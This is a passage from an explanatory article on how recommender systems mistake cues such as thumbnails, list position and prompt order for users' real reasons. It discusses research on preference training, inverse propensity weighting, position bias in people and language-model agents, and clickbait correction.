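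Moya and colleagues prove that a cue gets some weight whenever either route is open, unless the two terms in the formula cancel exactly, which they treat as a rare coincidence. But the terms do cancel in one important case, when viewers' choices follow a logistic curve in the difference between the plots and depend on nothing else, and the data measure plots perfectly. The cue then gets no weight, as in the first row of the table of plot labels. Real data seldom meet these conditions, because services measure people's reasons incompletely and choices need not follow a logistic curve.

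### Why more data and clean labels don't help

In the film example, the true click rates across the whole catalogue are 42% for films with faces and 18% for films without, a gap of 24 points. With 1,000 exposures of each kind, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 2 percentage points. With a million of each, it is about 0.06 points. A bigger log makes the 24-point estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the face's real effect, which is zero.

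Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this for pairs. They divide the model's shortfall on new data into a part due to the finite sample and a part due to the difference between training conditions and later conditions. More data of the same kind shrinks the first part towards zero but does not change the second, because even the best possible fit to the training data puts weight on the cue.

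Researchers tested this on a small neural network with artificial data. When they reversed the link between cues and true quality, the network picked the better item only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and larger training sets of the same kind didn't improve its accuracy. They also trained a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and number of employees only correlated with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time under training conditions and 64% of the time when the correlations were reversed. These experiments show that the mechanism works outside the simple formula, though the researchers created the correlations themselves and made them stronger than they would be in many real logs.

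Clean labels don't remove the problem either. In the film example, every click correctly reflects the viewer's reasons, but the face still gets a weight of 1.19 when the model has no data on plots, because several explanations can fit the same choices. As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good items that differ in the cue.

### Does preference training amplify these links?

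Some recommenders are language models that read a user's history and generate the next item. Engineers usually train them to imitate past choices, then apply direct preference optimization (DPO) to pairs of clicked and unclicked items. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim that DPO amplifies spurious correlations caused by confounders present when people made their choices. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment rose together, so a model might learn that people who buy one want the other.

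The proof assumes that the logarithm of the probability the model gives an item is a weighted sum of a circumstantial feature and features that matter. It also assumes that the circumstantial feature is more common among preferred items, which is equivalent to a nonzero $m_c$, and that the average push from each training step stays constant. Under these assumptions, the weight on the circumstantial feature grows in proportion to the number of steps.

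The assumption of a constant push is hard to accept after early training. DPO pushes less on a pair as the model ranks it correctly by a wider margin, so the remaining pressure comes increasingly from pairs the model ranks incorrectly. In many of those pairs the circumstantial feature will point to the rejected item, and training on them lowers the feature's weight. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the weight settles at a finite value. The proof therefore supports the claim that DPO increases such a weight at first, but not that it keeps increasing it.

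Zhao and colleagues also found, using real data, that models recommended the most popular groups of items more often and the least popular groups less often after DPO training. This fits the claim, though popularity isn't always a spurious proxy, since some viewers would give it as a reason for watching a film.

Their alternative, CausalDPO, groups training examples that seem to come from similar circumstances into clusters. It penalises differences in the model's outputs between clusters, which pushes the model towards patterns that hold in all of them. They tested it on restaurant, film and book data in which popularity, time period or exposure differed between training and test, and report an average improvement of 17.17% across four accuracy measures. On the Yelp data, CausalDPO placed the right item in the top ten in 1.53% of cases, compared with 1.02% for the best competing method.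 A pass through the book data took about 20% longer than with ordinary DPO.

These scores measure how well a model predicts what users did next, and users may have acted on cues. The method also does not penalize cues that work everywhere. If faces attract clicks in every season and for both popular and obscure films, the link between faces and clicks is the same in all clusters, so the penalty does not affect it.

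### When users' habits crowd out the items

A model can give too little weight to users' reasons without relying on a cue. *Breaker* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a marketing slot in the payment service of Meituan, a large Chinese platform for local services. The slot shows one item at a time, chosen from about 20. Some users click on almost anything and others on almost nothing. The data contain over 500 features, most of them about the user.

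In this setting a model can reduce its training penalty a great deal just by learning who clicks. Suppose its score for a user and an item is

$$\text{score} = u(\text{user}) + v(\text{user}, \text{item}).$$

The term $u$ helps to predict clicks, but it is the same for every item the user might see, so only $v$ affects which item comes first. The training penalty doesn't distinguish between the two, so a model may learn $u$ well and $v$ badly.

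Wang and colleagues found signs of this in a model they had trained for the slot. The most important item feature ranked only seventh overall, and the top user feature was six times as important. Adding the item features reduced the penalty by only 0.00005, but the penalty is already tiny for outcomes as rare as those the model predicts. In the study's two datasets, these outcomes followed about one exposure in 500 and one in 3,000.

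A better sign is how often the model's top choice was the item that a responding user had seen. In the dataset with 20 items, picking at random would score 5%. A standard model scored 5.04%, so it had learned almost nothing about which item to show. The service had assigned items to users at random when it collected these data, so confounding between user and item cannot explain the result.

Breaker, the replacement, groups users with similar characteristics and has a separate part of the network for each group. Because users within a group are alike, the network can predict less from their general tendency to click and has to rely more on the item. Breaker scored 6.4% on the same dataset, while a version with the same structure but without the grouping task scored 5.3%. During training, Breaker became worse at predicting which of the users who saw an item would respond to it, but better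 at choosing the item for each user. This would be expected if predictions had previously relied on users' habits at the expense of the items.

In a week of live tests in March 2023, Breaker raised conversions by 4.93% in one slot and 7.15% in another, compared with the models already in use. The absolute scores remain low, perhaps because people had no strong preferences among the handful of marketing messages used as items. Learning more about preferences also doesn't separate reasons from cues. A user may respond to one message over another because of its colour, and $v$ would include that effect too.

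### Knowing a user's biases and knowing a user's values

A service that learns how cues affect its users may not use that knowledge to benefit them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) gave a toy recommender varying amounts of information about users' biases, behaviour and values. They concluded that giving such a system information about people's biases is more dangerous than giving it information about their values.

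To see why, suppose that no thumbnail in the film example has a face at first, and that adding one causes any film's click rate to rise by 10 percentage points. Consider two systems designed to increase clicks. The first uses only this effect, and can raise the click rate from 30% to 40% by putting a face on every thumbnail, but viewers get the same mix of films as before. The second uses only information about which plots viewers like, and can raise the click rate to 50%, but it has to show them better films to do so.

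To correct a click log so that it shows what viewers value, a service has to estimate how much the face in the thumbnail contributed to the clicks and subtract it. If the service still earns its money from clicks, it can use the same estimate to choose thumbnails that attract more of them. Asking viewers why they clicked avoids this problem, but people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons.

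### From exposure to clicks to more exposure

Once a model gives weight to faces, its recommendations change the next log. Suppose the service responds to the click rates of 42% and 18% by giving films with faces 80% of exposures. Their share of clicks rises from 70% to 90%, although viewers are choosing as they did before. A model that uses an item's total clicks as a sign of quality will now favour faces more strongly, but one that uses clicks per exposure won't, because those rates haven't changed.

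The loop can also weaken itself. If studios notice that faces get exposure, they may add faces to films with weak plots. Suppose they do so for half of the 400 weak-plot films that had none. The click rate then falls to 33% for films with faces and rises to 23% for the rest, so a model trained on the new log gives faces less weight. This only happens if the service keeps showing films without faces. If it stops, the new log has no click data for those films, so it can't show that the model underrates the 100 with good plots.

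Position makes the loop harder to break. Suppose the service puts films with faces at the top of the list, where every viewer looks, and the others further down, where only half of viewers look. Films with faces keep their 42% click rate, but the others drop to 9% because half the viewers never see them. In a model without plots or positions, the weight on the face rises from 1.19 to 1.99. It stops there because retraining produces the same order, but the new log seems to confirm that order. Adding position to the model wouldn't help, because the films at the top are exactly the ones with faces. To separate the effects of faces and position, the service has to show some films out of their usual order.

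## Measuring the effect of list position

Position bias is the effect that an item's place in a list has, by itself, on its chance of being chosen. A service has to know how much each place adds to that chance, because otherwise its model can count the advantage of a high place as part of the item's appeal.

### The examination model

The usual starting point is to assume that people click on an item when they look at it and want it. For film $i$ in slot $k$ of the list,

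$$P(\text{click}) = e_k \times w_i.$$

Here $e_k$ is the chance that a viewer looks at slot $k$ (the slot's propensity), and $w_i$ is the chance that a viewer who looks at film $i$ wants it enough to click. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, point out that a service cannot observe either factor directly. Its log contains only clicks, so it has to infer both factors from their product.

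The formula assumes that whether a user looks at a film depends only on its slot, but a bright thumbnail three rows down can draw the eye. It also assumes that the slot doesn't affect whether the user wants the film, which is false if users trust the service and click on the top film because it is at the top. Finally, it treats each film separately, although someone who has found a good film usually stops looking.

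Even when the assumptions hold, $w_i$ isn't a film's true value, because correcting for position doesn't remove the effect of any other cue, such as a face on the thumbnail.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose film A is in slot 1, where every viewer looks, and gets clicks on 12% of its exposures. Film B is in slot 5, where a quarter of viewers look, and gets clicks on 5%. Dividing each click rate by the propensity of the slot gives

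$$\hat w_A = \frac{0.12}{1} = 12\%, \qquad \hat w_B = \frac{0.05}{0.25} = 20\%.$$

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for list position by counting each click as one divided by the propensity, which is the probability that a viewer looks at the item. In 1,000 exposures B gets 50 clicks, and each counts as four to account for the viewers who never looked. So viewers who see B want it more often than viewers who see A want A, even though A has the higher raw click rate.

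If a film has appeared in several slots, the service adds up its weighted clicks and divides by its total number of exposures $N$:

$$\hat w_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k \frac{M_{ik}}{e_k},$$

where $M_{ik}$ is the number of clicks on film $i$ in slot $k$. In training, the service can multiply the penalty for each click by the same weight. If the propensities are right, a model trained in this way on enough data approaches the one it would have learned from clicks by people who looked at everything.

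If the estimated propensities are wrong, the correction can mislead. Suppose the service estimates that half of viewers look at slot 5. B's corrected rate is then 10%, and A comes out ahead. B leads only if the propensity is below about 0.42, so an investigator can rank B above A with good evidence that it is below that threshold, even without an exact figure.

Large weights also magnify random error. With 1,000 exposures, the standard error of B's click rate is about 0.7 percentage points before the correction and 2.8 points after it. An equally popular film in a slot that only 1% of viewers look at would get about two clicks, each counting as 100, and the standard error of its corrected rate would be 14 points. Services often cap the weights to limit this noise, which leaves some position bias in the data. Weighting cannot help with films that were never shown, because they have no clicks.

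### Estimating how often people look

The most direct method is to show a small share of users their lists in random order. Every slot then holds the same mix of films on average, so differences in click rates between slots reflect how often people look at each slot. If slot 1 gets clicks on 8% of exposures and slot 5 on 2%, people look at slot 5 a quarter as often as slot 1. With 10,000 exposures of each slot, the standard error of that ratio is about 0.02. The method gives ratios rather than absolute propensities, but ratios are enough for ranking because an error in the scale multiplies every film's corrected rate by the same number.

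Random order makes the service worse for some users, who get lists full of films they don't want. The method also relies on people looking through a random list as they would an ordinary one. Someone who finds three poor films at the top may scroll further than usual, or give up.

Swapping neighbouring films does less harm, because the ranker usually gives them similar scores. The service swaps the films in slots 1 and 2 in the lists shown to a random half of users, then compares each film's click rate in the two slots. It repeats this for each later pair of neighbouring slots and multiplies the ratios of lower-slot to upper-slot click rates. If the first four ratios are 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.73, the propensity of slot 5 is 0.25 times that of slot 1.

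But errors build up along the chain. If each ratio is typically off by 3%, the figure for slot 5 is off by about 6% and the figure for slot 20 by about 13%. Using swaps also means assuming that a film's appeal doesn't depend on what is next to it, although moving a film changes what viewers see just before it.

A service may already have the data to measure the effect of position if the same film has appeared in different slots. Suppose it once assigned users at random to two rankers, and one put a certain film in slot 1 while the other put it in slot 5. The ratio of the film's click rates in the two slots then measures the effect without a new experiment. This doesn't make anyone's recommendations worse, but engineers can compare only slots that share films, and the people who saw the film in each slot have to be similar. If a Christmas film was in slot 1 in December and slot 5 in June,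 most of the difference in its clicks would be due to the season.

The remaining option is to estimate propensity and appeal jointly from the ordinary log. A popular version, the dual learning algorithm, alternates between two models. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm as weighting clicks by inverse propensity to learn which items are relevant, and by inverse relevance to learn how often people look at each position. This method disrupts users least because it needs no experiment, but it makes the strongest assumptions.

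If film A has only appeared in slot 1 and film B only in slot 5, B's 5% click rate fits a propensity of 0.25 and an appeal of 20% just as well as a propensity of 0.5 and an appeal of 10%. More clicks won't show which pair is right. The model has to use data from films that appeared in both slots, or assume that films with similar features are equally appealing. Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, add that if either of the two models has the wrong form, the estimates from both are in doubt.

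Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis object that existing methods estimate each propensity as a single number without showing how uncertain it is. Their model gives a range of plausible values for each propensity and each item's appeal. They concede that, in theory, their training procedure can shrink these ranges to single points, so they offer them as a useful rule of thumb rather than exact measures of uncertainty. An investigator can also repeat the correction with several plausible propensities and check whether the ranking changes.

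### What position changes for people

The travel site Expedia has run the random-order experiment on a large scale. An early draft of *The Power of Ranking* (Ursu, 2015) describes data in which about a third of hotel searches returned hotels in random order and the rest used Expedia's own ranking. Expedia accepted fewer purchases from the random searches because they provided data without position bias for training its ranker.

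*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used these data and found that position affects which hotels people click on but not which they book once they have clicked. In the random lists, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings, but the share of clicks that led to a booking was about the same at every position. In Expedia's own lists, that share was higher near the top because Expedia puts the hotels that people want near the top. An analyst who had only the data from Expedia's own lists could have wrongly concluded that a high position makes people like a hotel more.

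Ursu also fitted a model of shoppers who open hotel listings one after another, and estimated the average effect of position at $1.92. Earlier estimates, made without random order, were higher because they included part of the appeal of the hotels in high positions. According to the analysis, a high position makes a hotel easier to find but doesn't change what shoppers expect of it or how much they value it.

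Shoppers clicked on the top hotels more often but, once they had clicked, didn't book them more often. This is good evidence that position was a cue to click and not a reason to book. The result is an average, though, and it comes from a purchase that people consider with some care. It may not hold for films, since a viewer who starts whichever film is at the top might well watch it to the end.

In an ordinary list, the top film is there because a model predicted that the viewer would like it, so she may sensibly treat its position as a reason to choose it. But the service shouldn't then treat her click as independent evidence that the film suits her, because she was relying on the service's own prediction.

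Position in a social media feed can also affect which posts people choose without detectably changing how they rate them. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 American Reddit users looked at screenshots of the site's popular feed, each showing ten posts, and picked one to three they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the order so that each post could appear in any position with the same neighbours, except where the list wrapped around from bottom to top. The odds of picking a post were about 40% lower in positions 6 to 10 than at the top. Participants then rated six posts from each screenshot, and position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found them.

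Only 4.6% of participants named position as an influence on their choices, compared with 94% who named content. Chan and colleagues interpret this as an implicit bias. The shoppers in the stockings study likewise denied that position had affected their choice. But most participants may have been right about most of their choices. The top five positions received 57% of selections, compared with the 50% expected if position had no effect, so position moved only about one selection in 15 from the bottom half of the list to the top.

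*Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) reports a much steeper drop in a feed on the social network Bluesky. The feed shows posts about academic papers from accounts a user follows, and has over 1,000 users a day. Users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never appeared higher than fifth. The feed puts the newest posts first, so the gap can't come from a ranker that puts the most likeable posts at the top.

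The fourfold difference could still have other causes, as Greenwood and Garg acknowledge. For example, someone might open the feed to like a post that a friend has just made about a paper, and that post would naturally be first. Only a randomised order could rule this out. They mention an earlier study of an economics mailing list whose order was close to random, in which the paper listed first got 33% more views. That is a real effect of position, but far smaller than a factor of four.

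These differences matter when a service borrows a propensity from a published study. In the Reddit experiment, people picked posts in fifth place 78% as often as posts in first place. Using that figure, film B's corrected click rate is 6.4%, which is lower than A's. The Bluesky data would suggest a propensity of a quarter if the whole drop came from people being less likely to look at lower posts, and that would put B's corrected rate well above A's. Participants in the Reddit experiment had two minutes, ten posts and an instruction to choose, so they probably looked at nearly everything. A service has to measure propensities on its own pages, and again after a redesign.

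### Corrections on real search logs

Inverse propensity weighting works well in simulations where researchers generate the clicks from the examination model. Yu and colleagues tested it on real clicks from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. They trained rankers on 485,342 searches and scored them against human relevance judgements for 5,201 others. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the more relevant results are nearer the top of the first ten.

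| Training method | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Matching words only, no clicks | 0.4769 |
| Raw clicks | 0.4948 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.4925 |
| Dual learning algorithm | 0.4952 |
| Propensities that also use clicks elsewhere in the list | 0.5002 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 0.5020 |

Neither correction based on position alone was significantly better than using raw clicks. The dual learning algorithm did slightly better for the top result, but the improvement was much smaller than in the simulations.

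One likely cause is that Baidu's existing ranker already put relevant results at the top. Position and relevance were therefore correlated in the log, so a method that estimates both can attribute clicks to position when they were due to relevance. Islam and colleagues raise the same problem with tests of these methods in general, which typically assume that an item's position is unrelated to its relevance.

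The examination model also misdescribes what searchers do. Among Baidu searches with any clicks, about two thirds had a single click, a third had two, and about 1.2% had more. People stop when they have what they need, so they leave many relevant results unclicked even after looking at them. A training method that counts a result as irrelevant because people probably saw it and didn't click will mislabel many of these relevant results. Yu and colleagues tested a method that gave extra weight to results that were probably seen but not clicked, and it scored 0.4085, well below simple word matching.

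Their own method adds a third factor to the formula, the chance that a list gets any click. They assume this chance rises with the number of relevant results, and give less weight to searches where it is high, because those probably contain more relevant results that nobody clicked. The score was 0.4990 with this correction alone and 0.5020 with the position correction added. So position still mattered on Baidu, but correcting for it helped noticeably only when the method also allowed for people stopping early.

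All these gains are small, but every ranker already used a relevance score from a language model, which may have left little room for better use of clicks to improve the results. The judges also rated relevance to a search query, which is quite different from whether a film suits a particular viewer by her own reasons. The test is therefore better evidence about the examination model than about how much a film service would gain.

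Islam and colleagues avoid propensities. They first predict each item's past position from its features, then subtract the prediction from the actual position. The difference is the part of the position that the features don't explain. They multiply it by each feature and give the results to the click model as extra inputs, so that the model can separate the effect of a feature from the effect of the positions it led to. They report better rankings than existing corrections on benchmark and industrial data.

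The difference between an item's actual place and the place predicted from its features isn't enough by itself. The method works only if the old ranker was less predictable for some kinds of items, such as new ones with little history, than for others, which is often plausible. But the method fails if films with faces always fill the top places, as in the earlier example, because the features then predict the place perfectly and leave no difference to use.

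### Language models that shop

Some shoppers now have AI agents choose products for them, and these agents also respond to position. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES that displays eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products at random, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Three language models that can read screenshots each chose one product per page, across about 4,000 pages.

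All three models chose products in the top row more often than the same products in the bottom row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had about the same effect as halving its price. The effect was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-most column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two in the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it was about five times as likely to choose that product in the middle of the top row.

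The labels also made a difference. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the estimated chances with each label were:

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Because the labels were random, they carried no information about the products in this shop. In a real shop, an "Overall Pick" label might reflect good reviews or few returns, and many people would accept it as a reason to choose a product. The person whose money the agent is spending should decide whether that justifies more than quadrupling a product's chances. Position is easier to judge, since hardly anyone would want an agent to buy a stapler because it was in the second column.

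The examination model explains these results poorly. The agents received the whole page in one image, with all the information needed to choose, and were told to consider every product. A person may miss a product in the bottom row because they didn't scroll that far, but the agents didn't need to scroll. Neither replacing the page with a plain text list nor telling the agents to ignore position removed the effect. If a shop's log includes agents' purchases, propensities measured on people won't correct for the position effect in those purchases.

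Allouah and colleagues didn't run the same test on people, so their study can't show whether agents are more or less biased than the shoppers they replace. All three models date from 2025, and their particular biases may not last. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in a preview version and the top row in the official release.

### Language models that rank

A recommender can also use a language model as its ranker, giving it a prompt that contains the user's history and the candidate items. The prompt must list the candidates in some order, but users never see that order, so it can't be one of their reasons for choosing an item. If shuffling the candidates changes the ranking, the model is responding to something irrelevant to users' preferences.

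Researchers usually measure the effect of list position with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items pair by pair. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0, and exactly reversed ones −1.

In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) had LLaMA 3.3 70B rank the same films twice, reversing the list the second time. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.67 with 10 films, 0.55 with 20 and 0.47 with 30. At 0.47, about a quarter of all pairs of films switched relative order. A test with only 10 films would therefore have overstated the model's consistency with 30. Some of the disagreement may have been due to chance, because the model can give different answers to the same prompt.

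A later study by the same researchers, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026), removed that doubt. They read the rankings directly from the probabilities the models assigned to each candidate, so an identical prompt always gave an identical ranking, and only the order of the candidates could cause differences. They shuffled 25 candidates 20 times for each user, using three smaller models and data on films and books. Average agreement was between 0.58 and 0.70.

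Combining the rankings from three shuffles raised agreement to between 0.72 and 0.80. A slower method prompts the model for its top item, removes that item, shuffles the rest and repeats. It reached 0.76 to 0.83, but needed 25 passes through the model instead of one.

One method learns how a model favours each position in the prompt and adjusts for it. On the film data, where the researchers examined this for one of the models, the method gave candidates from every position a more equal chance of reaching the top five. It also placed at least one relevant item in the top five more often than any other method, for all three models on both kinds of data. Yet agreement between rankings from different shuffles fell to between 0.06 and 0.12. A ranker can treat positions equally on average and still be inconsistent, since one that ordered candidates at random would favour no position but would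 almost never give the same ranking twice. An investigator who checks only whether positions are treated equally, or only whether accuracy has improved, will miss this inconsistency.

In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) measured the effect of list position on a single item by moving one film through all 25 positions in the prompt while keeping everything else fixed. They repeated this for 300 candidate sets and averaged the film's output rank for each position. For films that the user was not recorded as choosing in the later data, the average rank differed by 3.09 between the best and worst positions in a ranker built on Llama 3.2 3B. The difference was 0.06 in a version designed to ignore the order of the candidates.

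The ordinary version depends on order partly because such models process each word using only the words before it. The model therefore scores the first film without using information about the others, but can use information about all of them when it scores the last. The redesigned version gives every candidate the same position number and restricts which parts of the prompt can influence one another. Both versions used the same training data and scoring method, so the comparison isolates the effect of the design fairly well.

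In this test, the redesigned version, which ignores order, ranked films less well than the ordinary version, with an nDCG@10 of 0.784 compared with 0.829. Scoring each film in a separate prompt removed the effect of order completely but lowered nDCG@10 to 0.763, perhaps because the model could no longer compare films. A different kind of model, which reads the whole list in both directions, had a range of 0.71 ranks and the highest nDCG@10, 0.876. It also differed in size and training, so reading in both directions may not be what helped. Still, the result shows that a ranker can be less sensitive to order without ranking less well.

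The positions that do best also vary between models. In the ranker that Zhang and colleagues trained, films did best a little way into the list and worse at the very start and towards the end. Bito and colleagues used a model from the same family without further training, and candidates near the start of the prompt were less likely to reach the top five than those further on. A service therefore can't correct for prompt order with figures from another service's model, just as it can't use propensities measured on another service's page.

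The order of candidates in the prompt can also affect the click log. Many services would naturally list candidates in the order the retrieval stage returned them, so a ranker that favours early positions also favours the items that retrieval put first. A film that gains three ranks this way will also get extra clicks. Inverse propensity weighting can correct those clicks for the film's position on the screen, but it doesn't stop the ranker from giving the film the same advantage next time, so the service has to shuffle the candidates in the prompt and test the ranker separately.

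## Measuring the effect of images, titles and other visible cues

A viewer who clicks on a film usually hasn't watched it yet, so she judges it by what the service shows her, such as the title, cover and running time, and by anything she has heard about it elsewhere. The dialogue and ending affect her only afterwards, when she decides whether to keep watching and whether the film was worth her time.

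Users see the title, cover and running time before they choose (visible features) and encounter the dialogue and ending only afterwards (post-choice features). A model trained on clicks learns mainly about the visible features. Accurate data on dialogue won't change this, because dialogue does little to predict a click that depends on the cover.

Clickbait is an item whose visible features lead users to expect something it doesn't provide. Zhu, Ma and Li (2023), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, ask whether users would still click if the title accurately described the content. Researchers can't answer this from an ordinary log, because it has no clicks on the same item under a different title.

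### Changing only the cover

A service can find out with the randomised thumbnail test described earlier, as long as it also records what viewers do after clicking. Suppose a horror film has a plain cover with only its title. The service tests two alternatives, a shocked face and a haunted house, and shows each of the three covers to 100,000 viewers:

| | Plain title | Shocked face | Haunted house |
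|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,400 |
| Viewers who finished | 2,400 | 2,700 | 3,300 |
| Viewers who gave up | 1,600 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| Share of clicks that led to a finish | 60% | 45% | 75% |

The cover with a face brought 2,000 more clicks than the plain cover but only 300 more finished viewings. If the face deterred nobody from clicking and didn't change how anyone watched, 15% of the extra viewers finished the film. The standard error of that figure is about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 viewers per cover, it would be about 10 points, which is too large to tell how disappointed the extra viewers were.

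The fall from 60% to 45% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the keenest viewers click on a film whatever its cover. If a new cover attracts more people, the extra viewers will tend to be less interested, even if the cover is honest. The rise from 2,400 to 2,700 finished viewings is misleading too, because the extra viewers might have watched something else. If they would otherwise have started other films and finished 40% of them, the service gained 300 finished viewings of this film but lost 800 of others. An investigator should therefore count everything viewers watch during the visit.

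The haunted-house cover produced 900 more finished viewings from only 400 more clicks, which extra viewers alone can't explain. The likely reason is that the cover showed that the film was horror, which attracted some people who like horror and put off some who don't. Many viewers would give genre as a reason for choosing a film, so the cover gives them accurate and relevant information.

Both covers raised clicks, so clicks alone can't distinguish them. The service can compare what viewers do after clicking, but a viewer can finish a film without being glad to have watched it. The service should also survey a random sample of everyone who clicked, including those who stopped watching, because a survey of only those who finished would miss most of the disappointed viewers.

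If the extra viewers had enjoyed the film as much as the others did, the investigator could not use satisfaction to detect a problem with the face and would have to rely on whether viewers accept the face as a reason.

The same experiment works for titles, but it is harder to change a title without changing the information in it. Replacing "A family moves into a haunted house" with "You won't believe what lives upstairs" adds a tease and drops the mention of the family. A cleaner test would keep the same facts in both titles and change only the tone.

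YouTube lets uploaders test different titles and thumbnails for a video. According to PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails*, the platform shows the versions equally for up to two weeks and picks the one with the most watch time per impression. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that a good title or thumbnail also helps viewers avoid clicking on the wrong videos, which a test based on click rates would ignore.

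Watch time per exposure is a better measure than click rate, but it can still favor a misleading cover. It is the click rate multiplied by the average watch time per click, so enough extra clicks can offset the shorter watch times of disappointed viewers. If people who finish the horror film watch 100 minutes and those who give up watch 10, the plain cover averages 2.6 minutes per exposure, the face cover 3.0 and the house cover 3.4. The house cover would score highest in a test of all three, but a test without it would favor the face cover over the plain one.

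Services may soon choose a different cover for each viewer. *What Would You Click?* (2026) tested a system that makes thumbnails to suit a person's tastes. Participants saw several thumbnails for the same video and clicked on the most appealing. They chose one from the new system 63.3% of the time and the original thumbnail 7.6% of the time. Part of that lead may come from the system having several versions on display. Participants compared the thumbnails side by side, so the result doesn't show how many more people would click on the video in a feed. They then watched the whole video and rated how well the thumbnail matched it. Studies of personalised covers need this rating because a system that tailors thumbnails to each viewer's tastes can also mislead each viewer in a different way.

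### Estimating the effect from clicks alone

A service with millions of items can't run an experiment on every cover. *Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to estimate the effect of visible features from an ordinary click log.

Their method starts from a causal diagram. In a conventional recommender, visible features and post-choice features combine into one description of the item, and that description and the user's tastes determine the score:

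$$\text{visible} \rightarrow \text{item} \leftarrow \text{post-choice}, \qquad \text{item} \rightarrow \text{score} \leftarrow \text{user}.$$

The new diagram adds an arrow directly from the visible features to the score, because a cover can lead someone to click on a film regardless of what it is like.

The model has two parts. The first produces $m$, how well the whole item matches the user. The second uses only the item's visible features and produces $v$, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they attract the user. The model is trained to predict past clicks from the product $m \times v$, and the second part is also trained to predict them by itself.

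To rank a film, the method also scores an imagined item that has the film's visible features and nothing else. Since nothing is known about the rest of this item, it gets the user's average match over the whole catalogue, $\bar m$. Its score, $\bar m v$, estimates how much of the appeal comes from the cover and title alone. The method subtracts this from the film's own score:

$$m v - \bar m v = (m - \bar m)\, v.$$

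Suppose a user's average match is 0.5. Film A has a match of 0.6 and a striking cover with $v = 0.9$, so its ordinary score is 0.54. Film B has a match of 0.8 and a dull cover with $v = 0.6$, so it scores 0.48 and ranks below A. After the subtraction, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.18, so B ranks first.

The formula doesn't completely remove the cover's direct effect. A third film with A's match and B's dull cover would score 0.06, which is below A. A striking cover still raises the score of films that match the user better than average. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two parts instead of multiplying them, in which case the subtraction leaves only $m$. One such version gave the best results on their news data.

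The method still uses visible features in the match $m$ to try to keep accurate information such as genre. But it has to learn from clicks how much of a cover's appeal belongs in $m$ and how much in $v$, and a misleading cover can get the same clicks as an accurate one.

The researchers tested the method on TikTok videos and on articles from a Norwegian news site, Adressa. They trained it only on clicks. For the test, they held back clicks that users had followed with a sign of satisfaction. On TikTok this meant liking, saving or finishing the video, and on Adressa it meant spending more than 30 seconds on the article. Only 39% of the TikTok clicks qualified, compared with 69% on Adressa. The results below are the average share of each user's held-back items that reached the top 20:

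| Training and ranking method | TikTok | Adressa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clicks | 6.35% | 16.12% |
| Visible features left out | 6.28% | 15.73% |
| Only satisfying clicks used for training | 5.20% | 16.11% |
| New diagram, no subtraction | 6.65% | 16.98% |
| New diagram with subtraction | 6.83% | 17.12% |

Leaving out the visible features made the results slightly worse, which suggests that titles and captions give people useful information. Training only on satisfying clicks gave much worse results on TikTok, probably because it discarded most of the data.

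Training with the separate route for visible features accounted for about 60% of the improvement on TikTok and 86% on Adressa. The subtraction, the best-known part of the method, contributed less. The improvement on Adressa grew when the researchers removed many of the articles that satisfied readers most often, so the method may help more where clickbait is common.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours items with attractive visible features, since it includes only items that somebody clicked. In the TikTok data, only the caption counted as visible, so the result provides little evidence about cover images. In another test, on Adressa, the researchers created fake articles by giving existing ones the titles and descriptions of articles that often disappointed readers. Their method usually ranked the fakes further below the real articles than ordinary training did.

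Another line of work tries to detect clickbait directly. *YTClickbait21K* (2026) provides human-labelled YouTube videos for training detectors that use thumbnails as well as titles. Earlier clickbait datasets dealt mostly with text. A detector could flag a misleading thumbnail before anyone clicks, but it would probably miss a face that attracts clicks without misleading anyone.

### Video length

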